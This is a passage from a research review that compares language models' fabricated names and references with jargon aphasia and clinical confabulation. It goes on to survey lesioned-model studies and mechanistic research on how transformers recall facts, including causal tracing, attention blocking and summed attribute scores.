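The monitor argument applies to near copies among fabricated references and packages. A model might invent names of all kinds and then reject the strange ones more often, leaving a surplus of names that resemble real ones. That surplus would not be evidence of partial retrieval. In Bang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o accepted blends of real names more readily than other inventions, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Differences in subject matter make the result harder to interpret.

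### K.C. and the filler device

The invented words of jargon aphasia, which researchers call neologisms, are the closest human precedent for a model's fabricated entities. *Deciphering the mechanisms of phonological therapy in jargon aphasia* describes people with this condition as speaking fluently but largely unintelligibly, often with a high proportion of nonwords.

Butterworth analysed a 24-minute interview with K.C., a 72-year-old retired solicitor, two months after a stroke. K.C. spoke 2,230 words at a normal speed. Of these, 164 were invented and 35 were real words that made no sense in context. His grammar was mostly sound, and his invented words usually took the right endings. Some had the form of English place names, such as "Exshire" and "Emchurch".

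K.C. paused for at least a quarter of a second before 51% of his invented words, compared with 18% of his real words. This is evidence against an older theory that such speech pours out unchecked, which predicts that invented words appear in fluent stretches. Since people also tend to pause between clauses, Butterworth repeated the comparison without the words that started clauses, and the gap was just as wide (47% against 10%). About half of the invented nouns followed a pause, compared with fewer than a quarter of the real ones. Healthy speakers pause in the same way before words that are hard to predict. Butterworth concluded that K.C. was searching for a word, failing to find it, and putting something else in its place.

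A failed search could produce a badly distorted target or a word not based on any target, so the pauses alone cannot distinguish the two. Butterworth therefore sorted the errors by what they resembled. He counted two items as related if they shared at least four features, each being a sound or its position in the syllable.

| K.C.'s error | Number | Average silence before it | How common its first sound is in English |
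|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong real word | 35 | 0.14 seconds | 3.6% |
| Invented, like the presumed target or a nearby word | 41 | 0.30 seconds | 4.1% |
| Invented, like other invented words only | 55 | 0.49 seconds | 2.2% |

Many of the 55 invented words came in chains of similar-sounding words. In rough spelling, K.C. said "bandicks", then "zandicks", then "landacks", with real words in between. The first sounds of his real nouns, verbs and adjectives each begin 4.2% of English words on average. For the 55 invented words, the average was 2.2%, close to the 2.7% expected if he had picked at random from the 36 possible first sounds.

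Butterworth proposed that a "device" supplied these words by stringing sounds together almost at random, within the rules of English. The device keeps recent sounds available for a short time, which would explain the chains. Butterworth called this a strategy but did not mean that K.C. used it consciously. In the terms used for language models, the device fills in after a retrieval failure. Checking failed too, because K.C.'s link between sounds and meanings was damaged in both directions and he could not hear that an invented word didn't mean what he intended.

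The way some patients recover fits this account. They start to leave silent gaps where they used to invent words, apparently because they still cannot find the right ones. Butterworth suggested that they may have regained the ability to check their speech or given up a strategy that was not working.

### Distorted targets

The rival explanation is that every invented word starts as a real one. Hugh Buckingham and Andrew Kertesz, who also thought that these patients had trouble finding words, suggested in 1976 that some neologisms arise when the patient selects the wrong word and then distorts its sounds. "Cat" might become "dog" and then "dov", which does not resemble "cat".

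Butterworth thought the first sounds of the 55 invented words showed that they were not distorted real words. Distorted real words should start with common sounds, as real words do, but these did not. The argument works only if distortion usually leaves the first sound unchanged or replaces it with another common one. Replacing it at random would produce the same 2.2%.

The longer silences are fairly weak evidence. The difference between 0.30 and 0.49 seconds passed a one-sided test at the 5% level, but it would narrowly fail the more usual two-sided test.

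Sorting errors by resemblance has a more basic problem when nobody knows the target. K.C. was talking freely, so Butterworth had to infer what he meant, with help from members of Cambridge's mathematics department, some of whom had code-breaking experience. If K.C. distorted a word that none of them could guess, Butterworth could not count the result as a distortion, and he attributed it to the device if it resembled another invented word. He left 68 of the 164 inventions out of both groups, and thought that some of them might have had targets too.

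In picture naming, researchers don't have to guess which word the speaker intended. They can also estimate chance resemblance by comparing each invented word with the names of pictures from other trials. *Neologism production in jargon aphasia* studied a patient, L.T., whose everyday speech consisted almost entirely of invented words but who could give a separate answer to each picture. His nonwords would have sounded like nonsense to a listener, but they resembled the pictures' names more than chance predicts, so he was retrieving something about the intended words at least some of the time.

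L.T. also differed from K.C. in that his nonwords had the normal English distribution of sounds, and his errors depended strongly on how common a sound was. The near-random first sounds that led Butterworth to propose the device may therefore be specific to K.C., or to one way of sorting K.C.'s words.

Schwartz, Wilshire and colleagues (2004), in *Origins of Nonword Phonological Errors in Aphasic Picture Naming*, tested whether explaining nonwords requires a second origin. In Dell's network, every nonword arises while the speaker is retrieving the sounds of a selected word. The patients' errors did not support a separate origin and fitted a single process that retrieves sounds from left to right. Olson, Halloran and Romani (2015), in *Target/error overlap in jargonaphasia*, also argued for one origin.

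A single source can even account for chains like K.C.'s. If the target's sounds are only weakly active, sounds still active from earlier words can replace them. *Sources of Phoneme Errors in Repetition* reports that patients with more severe speech problems repeated earlier sounds more, and that nonwords with and without such repetition tended to occur together. It attributes both to weak activation of the target's sounds.

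The evidence now favours weak retrieval over a separate device, but the two theories become hard to tell apart in the worst cases. When the target word contributes almost nothing, the error consists almost entirely of leftover and default sounds, which is nearly what the device was supposed to supply. Researchers can measure how much of the target survives on average, and L.T.'s results show that this amount can be above zero even when no single error reveals it.

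The dispute is unresolved, and *Logopenic progressive aphasia with neologisms* still lists distortion, filling in and the two-stage combination as candidates. It notes that large groups of patients with severe aphasia are hard to study. It also gives a common definition of a neologism as a nonword that shares less than half of its sounds with the target. This definition excludes the clearest distortions from the start, much as a score cutoff moves real papers into or out of a group of fabricated citations.

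### Damaging a language model on purpose

Since 2025, several groups have damaged language models and compared the results with aphasia. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) and *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) focus on two classic types, Broca's aphasia (halting, reduced speech) and Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech that often makes little sense). The second paper reports that damaging selected components produces more aphasia-like decline on a clinical test than random damage of the same size.

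A damaged language model can match the test score of a person with aphasia but have different symptoms. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set weights to zero in five models with about a billion parameters each. Another model scored 112,426 of their outputs and 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia for the same clinical symptoms. The damaged models showed every symptom on the list, but in proportions largely unlike those of patients. Damage to early layers disproportionately caused problems with meaning and grammar, while damage to later-middle layers caused more problems with sounds and fluency.

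Yang, Guan and colleagues used picture naming, which allows a direct comparison of error types. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time in LLaVA 1.6, an open model that accepts images. They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units affected and amount of noise, each with 50 random seeds. The damaged model called peas "corn" (semantic), a pen "pencil" (mixed) and a tractor "sassd" (nonword).

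For 97.8% of patients, at least one run matched the patient's counts on six or more of seven response types, within the variation normally seen between two tests of the same person. This test was very generous, because the match could come from any of 200,000 runs. The share fell to 55.8% when Yang and colleagues used the median across seeds instead of the best run. They also compared five random draws from the model's real results with five from shuffled results, which preserved the frequency of each error type but not which types occurred together. The real draws matched six types for 34.9% of patients and the shuffled ones for 25.8%. Damage seems to produce human-like combinations of errors, but the advantage over shuffled results was modest, and there was none when five matching types were enough.

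Sound-based errors were the clear exception. They peaked at 8.4% of responses in the most susceptible layer, whereas patients who mainly make such errors make them on about 38% of pictures.

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, then asked whether the same pictures cause the same errors in people with aphasia and in LLaVA, a general-purpose model. Dell's network has two steps by design, so its success is partly circular evidence for two steps. Nobody designed LLaVA to imitate speech, and it has no separate stage for assembling sounds. The researchers predicted that its errors of meaning would match those of 88 patients but its errors of sound would not.

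| Response | Correlation across 175 pictures |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 |
| No response | 0.42 |
| Mixed | 0.41 |
| Nonword resembling the target | 0.35 |
| Semantic | 0.32 |
| Sound-based | 0.11 |
| Nonword unlike the target | 0.08 |

The last two correlations are statistically indistinguishable from zero, as predicted. Nonwords that resemble the target don't fit this division neatly, because they are also errors of sound. Yang and colleagues had left the prediction for these nonwords open, and they attribute the correlation to general difficulty, with hard pictures producing more errors in both patients and model but through different faults. The same explanation could account for part of the other correlations. The patients' most frequent error type, excluding failures to respond, did not match the model's on any individual picture.

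LLaVA can also be used to test the mixed-error argument, because activation in a transformer doesn't flow back from later layers to earlier ones while it computes a token. In the July study, after stricter scoring, about 20% of the damaged model's meaning-related errors were mixed, compared with about 18% of the patients'. The scoring differed too much for a close comparison, and neither study calculated the chance rate. Still, a system without that kind of feedback can produce a similar share of mixed errors to patients, so a high share isn't evidence of feedback until someone subtracts the share expected by chance.

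How evenly the model spreads its output probabilities may be more useful than the error types. The November study measured this spread over all possible first tokens in the damaged model, from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (perfectly even). Correct answers averaged 0.27, semantic and mixed errors 0.39, and nonwords unlike the target 0.83. In a damaged model, a related wrong word tends to come from competition among a few strong candidates, and an invented word tends to appear when no token is much more likely than the rest. This resembles the contrast between selection failure and filling in. But the noise that causes the invented words also flattens the probabilities. An undamaged model that invents a reference has no such noise, and may assign a high probability to its first token.

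### From sounds to tokens

Related items also compete in language models, and the models' errors also tend to be the right kind of word for the context. K.C. put invented nouns where nouns belonged and gave them English endings. A language model asked for a Norwegian town gives a name that looks like one. In both cases, the correct form shows that knowledge of the category is intact, but it shows little about whether the speaker or model retrieved the target.

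Resemblance in sound mostly does not carry over to text models. A text model splits words into tokens according to how often letter sequences occur together, and Yang and colleagues found almost no relation between similarity in tokens and similarity in sound for the names in the picture test. Spelling still gives a text model some indirect information about sound, and the damaged LLaVA called a pear a "pair". It also produced many nonwords that share sounds with the target, but the scoring rule is lenient and requires only one shared first or last sound. Under the heaviest noise, 38.5% of the nonwords still met this rule, and without a chance baseline it is unclear how many did so by coincidence.

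When comparing fabricated package names or titles, it helps to count shared tokens as well as shared letters, because two names can differ by one letter and have quite different tokens, or differ by ten letters and share their first token. So a small edit distance between two package names is not equivalent to a slip like saying "mat" for "cat".

The two steps in Dell's network have only a loose counterpart in a language model. The network selects a whole word before it assembles the sounds, but a language model does not have to select a whole name before it starts writing. It may write the first token of a long name while several endings are still possible. The text already written then influences what follows, which resembles K.C.'s chains in one respect. For example, an invented author's name at the start of a reference could make a title from that author's supposed field more likely,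 even if the model had retrieved neither the name nor the title.

Pauses have no direct equivalent in a standard language model, which does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. The nearest substitute is the spread of its probabilities for the next token. Models that reason in writing before answering can take longer over hard questions, but the length of their reasoning depends on many things besides the search for a name.

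The biggest difference between patients and language models is whether the target was ever stored. Patients usually knew the words before their stroke, and *Lexical retrieval in fluent and nonfluent aphasia* describes failed access to intact words as the prevailing explanation of their errors. A language model may never have had the target in its weights. Research on aphasia can therefore help to distinguish weak retrieval from filling in, but it offers hardly any guidance on recognising an encoding failure.

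## Confabulation after brain damage

People with aphasia usually once knew the words they cannot find. Amnesia can leave a patient closer to the position of a model that has no stored answer, because a brain that no longer records new events may hold no memory of yesterday. Many amnesic patients say they don't remember. Others give a false answer and believe it, which neurologists call confabulation. *A longitudinal study of confabulation* (Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues, 2016) defines it as statements or actions that unintentionally conflict with the patient's history, background, or present or future situation.

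*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who has frontal brain damage. He said correctly that he was married and had four children, but he also said he had been married for four months, when it had been 30 years. When someone asked how he could have four children after four months, he said they were adopted. They were his biological children, and he did not mean to deceive anyone.

### Kinds of confabulation

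Berlyne distinguished momentary confabulations, which are rooted in real memories and usually answer a question, from fantastic ones in 1972. Kopelman introduced the terms "provoked" and "spontaneous" in 1987. He regarded provoked confabulation as a normal response to a faulty memory and attributed spontaneous confabulation to frontal damage combined with amnesia.

Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tested whether the two kinds of confabulation are degrees of one disorder. They classed patients as spontaneous confabulators if they had ever acted on a false memory, and measured provoked confabulation by the wrong words patients produced when recalling a list. Among 16 amnesic patients, each kind could occur without the other, which suggests that they are separate disorders.

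Many false answers fit neither definition because the patient gives them in conversation and never acts on them. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, calls these momentary confabulations and describes them as the most commonly reported form. His other categories are wrong words in memory tests, false ideas that patients act on, and fantastic stories. When a model answers a question with an invented reference, the answer most resembles a momentary confabulation.

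### What the false memories contain

La Corte, Serra and colleagues (2010), in *Confabulation in Alzheimer's disease and amnesia*, classified 424 confabulations by content. Ten people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 8 confabulating patients with amnesia produced them while answering a long set of questions called the Confabulation Battery. The largest category was habits, in which a patient reports a routine or over-learned information as a single event. For example, a hospital patient might say he went to work yesterday. Habits made up 42% of confabulations in the Alzheimer's group and 62% in the amnesia group. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that bizarre or implausible answers made up less than 5%.

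In the 2016 study, 13 confabulating patients took the 165-question battery twice, about a year apart. They produced 471 confabulations the first time and 396 the second. The table gives the average share of each main type.

| Type | What the patient reports | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | A routine or well-known event in place of a specific one | 37% | 36% |
| Misplacement | A real event or fact in the wrong time or place | 19% | 19% |
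| Confusion | A related event, or the wrong family member | 18% | 20% |
| Fabrication | Something plausible with no recognisable link to a real event | 18% | 20% |

On these figures, about three-quarters of confabulations come from something the patient knew, and a fifth look like new inventions. Misplacements and confusions resemble interference between stored items, while fabrications resemble filling in a gap.

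The percentages make the boundaries between categories look more secure than they are. Raters classed anything they could not trace as a fabrication, so the fabrications probably include distorted memories that no relative recognised. Butterworth had the same problem with K.C.'s invented words. Conversely, an answer classed as a habit could be a sensible guess rather than a retrieved memory. A man with no memory of yesterday who simply guessed would also say that he went to work, because on most days of his life that was true.

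The battery's raters also counted small distortions as ordinary errors, not confabulations. They counted a wrong year as a confabulation only if it was off by more than five years.

When patients confabulated on a question, they did so again a year later in 45% of cases, and 73% of those repeats were of the same type. If type were unrelated to the question, only about a quarter would match, given the shares in the table. But some questions lend themselves to one type of answer, such as a habit when the question is about yesterday. Dalla Barba and colleagues conclude that patients tend to give the same response each time, but they compared only the types of answer, not the answers themselves.

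### Competing explanations

The psychologist Morris Moscovitch and his colleagues proposed that confabulating patients have lost *strategic retrieval*, the ability to deliberately search memory and judge what they find, and so accept the first thing that comes to mind. Moscovitch and Melo argued for this in 1997. In 2006, Gilboa and colleagues tested whether patients could distinguish items they had seen from very similar ones, and found confabulating patients who could not.

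In *Confabulation and the Control of Recollection*, Burgess and Shallice (1996) analysed how healthy volunteers recalled recent everyday events. They built a model of recall that separates specifying what to look for from checking what is retrieved. If the model is right, damage to different parts of this process should produce different patterns of confabulation.

One of Schnider's patients, a retired psychiatrist, repeatedly left therapy sessions because she was convinced that she worked at the hospital and had patients to see. Her belief drew on real experience but was out of date. Schnider proposes that the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes, normally signals that such a memory does not apply to the present. Recordings of brain activity suggest that this signal comes within 200 to 300 milliseconds, before people recognise what the memory contains.

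His test uses a long series of pictures, some of which recur. In the first run, people point out each picture they have already seen, which they can do from a feeling of familiarity alone. They then go through the same pictures again and must point out only those that recur within the new run. Every picture is now familiar, so they have to distinguish pictures they saw a few moments ago from those they saw only in the earlier run. Healthy people and non-confabulating amnesic patients do about as well as before. Patients who act on their confabulations claim more and more often to have seen a picture in the current run when they haven't.

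Gianfranco Dalla Barba attributes confabulation to a distorted sense of personal time. On his account, patients who cannot retrieve the memory of a single event mistake a repeated event for it. Schnider objected in 2013 that nobody had proposed an experimental test of this idea. A year later, Serra and colleagues reported one, in which people saw some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients mistook repeated items for ones they had seen only once, unlike amnesic patients who did not confabulate. The patients who made this mistake more often also gave more habits as answers on the battery.

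| Account | Expected content | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic retrieval, or control of recollection | Whatever the question most readily brings to mind, on any subject | Some confabulating patients do no worse than other amnesic patients on tests of mental control |
| Failure to filter out irrelevant memories | Real but outdated memories, which patients act on | Few patients with momentary confabulations fail the picture test |
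| Confusion of time | Habits, in answers about the patient's past, present and future | Fabrications need a further explanation |

All of these accounts predict that patients will report habits as memories, so such reports can't show which account is right. In 1999 Burgess and McNeil described a patient who gave routines in place of specific events, and they attributed this to poor mental control. Dalla Barba's group attributes the same kind of error to confusion about time.

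The subject matter of confabulations is somewhat more informative. Patients in the 2016 study confabulated more about their own lives than about impersonal facts. The time account predicts this difference, but a general failure of checking does not. But questions about the current date and place, which also depend on personal time in Dalla Barba's theory, produced some of the fewest confabulations. Lenient scoring of wrong dates may partly explain that low number.

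Results are mixed on whether patients who confabulate do worse on tests of mental control. Schnider found that patients who acted on their confabulations scored no worse than other patients with equally severe amnesia. In the 2016 study, only four patients did badly on such a test, and they confabulated no more than the rest. But Bajo and colleagues, who followed patients for nine months, found that confabulation was associated with both worse memory and more errors of control.

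The picture test has the clearest supporting evidence, at least for patients who act on false memories. Those who did worse on it were more disoriented, and individual patients stopped confabulating as they became able to pass it again. Dalla Barba and La Corte question its relevance because the runs are at most about an hour apart, while patients confabulate about events from much longer ago. Even so, tasks like this one and Serra's have distinguished between the theories better than the content of the false memories has.

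### Questions nobody can answer

An older theory holds that patients fill gaps in their memory to avoid embarrassment. If so, they should invent most when there is nothing to remember. The battery therefore includes 30 questions to which healthy people reply "I don't know". Half are about the patient's life, such as what he or she did on March 13, 1985, and half are about public matters, such as what Marilyn Monroe's father did.

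The 13 patients usually recognised that they could not answer these questions. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy on questions about their own age or address, which they answered best. They did confabulate some answers, and did so more often than on questions about the date or the meanings of words.

The closest match to asking a model about an invented person is in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, which used questions about things that do not exist. Confabulating patients showed no increased tendency to answer them. This is better evidence against gap-filling than the question about 1985, because a patient may be embarrassed not to know a name that other people might know, but has no reason to be embarrassed about forgetting an ordinary day decades ago. However, the study had only 16 patients and could have missed a modest tendency.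 Schnider still thinks gap-filling explains some momentary confabulations.

Some patients are exceptions. Medical Xpress' *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?* (2009) reports on a patient with severe amnesia who answered such questions with detailed false memories. Dalla Barba and Decaix, who studied the patient, named the condition confabulatory hypermnesia and knew of no earlier case. The British Psychological Society describes another patient, M.L., who confabulated equally often on easy and impossible questions. M.L. answered "tailor" when asked about the job of Baudelaire's sister, while healthy people said they didn't know.

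Language models seem closer to these two patients than to typical confabulators. In the test by Bang and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted most names made by blending real ones. Models have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar, but it evidently does not always stop them from answering. The comparison is uneven, because a patient in an interview can always say "I don't know", while Kim and colleagues found that models gave that answer much more often once the instructions allowed it.

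### A false memory and a failed check

The philosopher William Hirstein argued in *Brain Fiction* (2005) that confabulation requires two faults. First, a system for memory or perception produces something false. Then the processes that should reject it, which depend largely on the frontal lobes, fail.

On this view, amnesia alone is not enough to cause confabulation. It removes memories without necessarily producing false ones, and a patient who can still check their memories can notice that nothing convincing has come to mind. Schnider and colleagues followed eight confabulating patients, seven of whom eventually stopped. Patients who stop almost always remain amnesic, so memory loss alone cannot have sustained the confabulation. Frontal damage alone is not enough either. Two patients compared with M.L. had frontal damage but did not confabulate, and only a minority of people with typical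 orbitofrontal damage develop lasting confusion about what is real.

Dalla Barba and La Corte make the stronger claim that amnesic patients never confabulate if they have completely lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The hippocampus is essential for remembering events, and in their theory at least part of it must survive to turn distorted information into a personal memory. A review of 79 confabulating patients found none with hippocampal damage, and they cite 28 further cases. Schnider disagrees and points to confabulating patients with extensive hippocampal damage. One was a young lawyer with encephalitis who searched desperately for her files because she believed a court was expecting her. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that the inflammation was severe only on the left. The case therefore doesn't settle what happens when both sides are destroyed.

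They also object to any theory with an inner check. A process that lets only true memories through would need a way to distinguish them from false ones, and they say the theories don't explain how it could do this. Researchers can at least test whether models have a usable check, as Spracklen and colleagues did by asking models to judge package names the models had invented.

Hirstein's first fault has no exact equivalent in a model. A patient's memory has to malfunction before a false event comes to mind, but a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens whether or not it has stored the answer. It always has a candidate answer, so whether it fabricates depends more on the check.

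*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a confabulation can be accurate, which would mean that the fault lies in how the person arrived at it. Similarly, a model with no record of Aasheim could guess a Norwegian town and happen to choose the right one, Molde. Studies that collect only wrong answers miss these lucky guesses, so they undercount filling in, especially when there are few plausible answers.

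### Whether models confabulate

Some researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" for models' errors. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, argue that a hallucination is a false perception, so the word implies that a model has sensory experiences. They also argue that "confabulation" is more considerate towards people with mental illness and makes it clearer that there is no intent to deceive. Their last reason is that healthy people confabulate too when they reconstruct everyday memories. They acknowledge that both words are borrowed from psychiatry and that using either one describes the model as if it were a person.

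One objection to comparing model fabrications with confabulation is that a language model has no episodic memory, the memory for events a person has lived through. On this view, clinical confabulation conflicts with the patient's own life, while a model that invents a journal article is wrong about the world. This is a strong objection to applying the theories of Schnider and Dalla Barba to models, because those theories concern a person's place in time. It is a weaker objection to using the word "confabulation" for models, since patients also confabulate about history and public figures.

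The other objection to the term "confabulation" is that it implies belief. Henry really thought that he had adopted his children, but researchers disagree about whether a model believes anything, and it is hard to call a model sincere when it rejects its own invented package a moment later. The term is useful for describing a plausible but unchecked answer. It is misleading when it suggests a disorder in an otherwise sound memory, because a model produces right and wrong answers by the same normal process.

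Sui and colleagues also argue that confabulated text has value because it is more like a story. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to estimate the probability that a text tells a story, then applied it to three collections of conversations.

| Collection | Who wrote the answers | False answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
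| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote the false ones | 0.655 | 0.638 |

False answers scored higher in every collection, but the difference is small in HaluEval, the only one whose false answers all came from a recent chatbot. The difference is largest in FaithDial, where people wrote the original answers. Sui and colleagues also found that texts with higher story scores were more coherent, but their statistical model fitted the data very poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.004 (0 means that including the story score doesn't improve the fit). The results apply more to conversation than to fabricated entities, since a package name or a reference has hardly any room for a story.

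### Confabulating on request

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, collected human confabulations for comparison with those of models. One English-speaking non-expert answered 212 questions in nine fields from memory, without looking anything up. Marín paired each answer with a correct one of similar length and found that the errors took different forms depending on the kind of knowledge:

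- On rules and procedures, the answers kept the vocabulary of the field but got the facts wrong. An answer about an American retirement account, for example, invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals.
- On technical specifications, they kept the standard form of an explanation and changed the content. The non-expert described a database command that groups rows as one that divides work between computers.
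- On how things work, they borrowed a mechanism from a neighbouring topic. An answer about gene editing described the repair of misfolded proteins.

To measure the differences, Marín converted the texts into embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when texts are similar. Marín then tested whether the correct answer lay closer to the question than the invented one did, which would happen half the time by chance. It did for 87.8% of questions about how things work, but for only 56.9% of those with template-like answers. Marín argues that a borrowed mechanism brings in vocabulary from elsewhere, while a template with the wrong content still looks right. But all the answers came from one person, so the gap could partly reflect what that person knew.

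These answers also provide a rough version of the chance baseline that studies of fabricated references lack. The average cosine similarity between the non-expert's answers and the correct ones was between 0.72 and 0.92, depending on the embedding model, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Someone who doesn't know an answer can therefore come close to its wording just by staying on topic and using the right form. However, the non-expert may have half-remembered some of the facts, so the similarity may not reflect chance alone.

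Marín instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write plausible false answers to the same questions, and it came closer still, at 0.86 to 0.96. It may have known many of the correct answers and altered them, or it may just write in a style more like theirs.

Marín also expected the method to fail when a false answer differs from the true one only in a detail, such as Sydney given as the capital of Australia. On a set of common misconceptions, it scored 0.365, where 0.5 is guessing, because the false answers tended to lie closer to the questions than the true ones did. A second measure, which compares the direction from question to answer with the usual direction for correct answers, scored 0.535, and neither measure would be likely to distinguish Moss from Molde.

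## How a transformer recalls a fact about an entity, and where recall breaks

When a model gives Moss as Aasheim's birthplace, researchers with access to its weights can trace how it processes the question layer by layer and look for where recall goes wrong. Most of what they know about recall in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, comes from prompts that end just before the model has to supply a single fact.

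Take the prompt "Ingrid Aasheim was born in the town of". Researchers call Ingrid Aasheim the subject, "was born in the town of" the relation, and the answer an attribute of the subject. If the model had stored her dictionary entry, recall would run as follows on the usual account:

1. In the early layers, attention combines the tokens of the name. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the whole name comes together at its last token, perhaps "heim".
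2. Early and middle MLP layers add attributes to the hidden state of "heim", such as Norwegian, botanist, Moss and Molde. The relation comes later in the prompt, so this state cannot yet depend on what the prompt asks for.
3. Attention carries the relation to the final token, "of".
4. In later layers, attention at "of" extracts a fitting attribute from the state of "heim", and the model writes "Molde".

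A fault in step 2 could leave Molde out of the state, while a fault in step 4 could make the model extract Moss even though the state contains Molde.

### Adding noise and blocking attention

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed much of this account with a method they named causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, three times on each of 1,000 facts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the normal run. The effect of that state is

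effect = P(right answer, with noise and the state restored) − P(right answer, with noise)

Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. Meng and colleagues also discovered an early site, in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where restoring one state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Restoring only an MLP's output at this site recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only attention's output recovered 1.6. They inferred that the middle MLP layers work like a lookup table, with the subject as the key and its properties as the entry.

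Causal tracing locates information in a model but doesn't show how it moves. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues blocked attention from the final token to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time, in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Blocking attention to the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and did so in higher layers. The relation therefore reaches the final token before the attribute does.

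One way to see what the subject's state contains is the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate state to score every token in the vocabulary. At the subject's last token, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off early MLP layers cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

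The high-scoring tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark". Those for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". So wrong candidates can be present before the model selects an answer.

In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer made an update to the final token in which the eventual answer ranked first. It had ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's state, so attention did much more than copy the top-ranked candidate. Attention may even store some facts, since in 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) linked the subject directly to the answer.

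### One sum, several kinds of error

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that recall in Pythia-2.8b is more complicated than looking up one attribute and outputting it, which is what the four steps suggest. They measured how much each attention head directly raises the score of each possible next token, and whether that contribution comes from the subject or the relation.

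Some attention heads respond to the subject, regardless of what the prompt asks about it. When the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country, one of them still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads respond to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whoever the subject is. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the final token also raise the scores of answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one. Most of these components could not answer the question alone, but the subject and the relation both add to the correct answer's score, so it usually has the highest total.

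Chughtai and colleagues studied only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten, but the idea can be extended to errors. In the made-up example below, the name adds the first number in each sum. The relation adds 2 points to Molde and Moss, 3 to Oslo (a more common answer) and none to "botany".

| What the name brings up | Molde | Moss | Oslo | botany | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
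| Her birthplace most strongly | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Molde |
| Her birthplace, but Moss more strongly | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Moss |
| Moss, with no birthplace stored | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | Moss |
| Only that it sounds Norwegian | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Oslo |

Moss scores highest, with 7 points, whether or not the model ever stored Aasheim's birthplace. Only the score for Molde differs, which is one reason to measure the probability of the right answer as well as the model's answer. When the name contributes almost nothing, the relation determines the answer, and the model fills in a typical town. If this account is right, selection failure and filling in both result from the same addition with different inputs.

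### How many layers a fact needs

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that recall usually takes several layers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts it had completed correctly. For each prompt, they froze the subject's state at one layer, passed that state to every higher layer, and looked for the lowest layer at which they could freeze it and still get the correct answer. That layer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. This supports the older account's claim that the subject's attributes are ready early.

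They then tested which of the lower layers were necessary. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they filled the layers they wanted to skip with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", those layers were unnecessary. The shortest routes they found had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the input vector as one. A third of Llama's routes and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer.

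About 80% of the facts also had a second, longer route that ended at a much higher layer, around 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues found these routes by forcing the model to use them, and it may not use them normally. Still, they make encoding failures harder to diagnose, because a fact that the early layers fail to supply may be available by another route.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose a different account of how transformers store facts. They trained a one-layer transformer on random pairings of subjects and attributes. The model stored the facts in the subjects' embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer), and the MLP learned only to select the attribute for the given relation. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with ones that encoded new pairings, the same MLP worked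 without retraining.

It is unclear how far this applies to full-size models. A name like Aasheim shares its tokens with other names, so no single token's embedding could hold her birthplace. When Geva and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a subject's tokens in GPT-2 XL, only 4% of the highest-scoring words were related to the subject, a much smaller share than in later layers.

### Early-site and late-site errors

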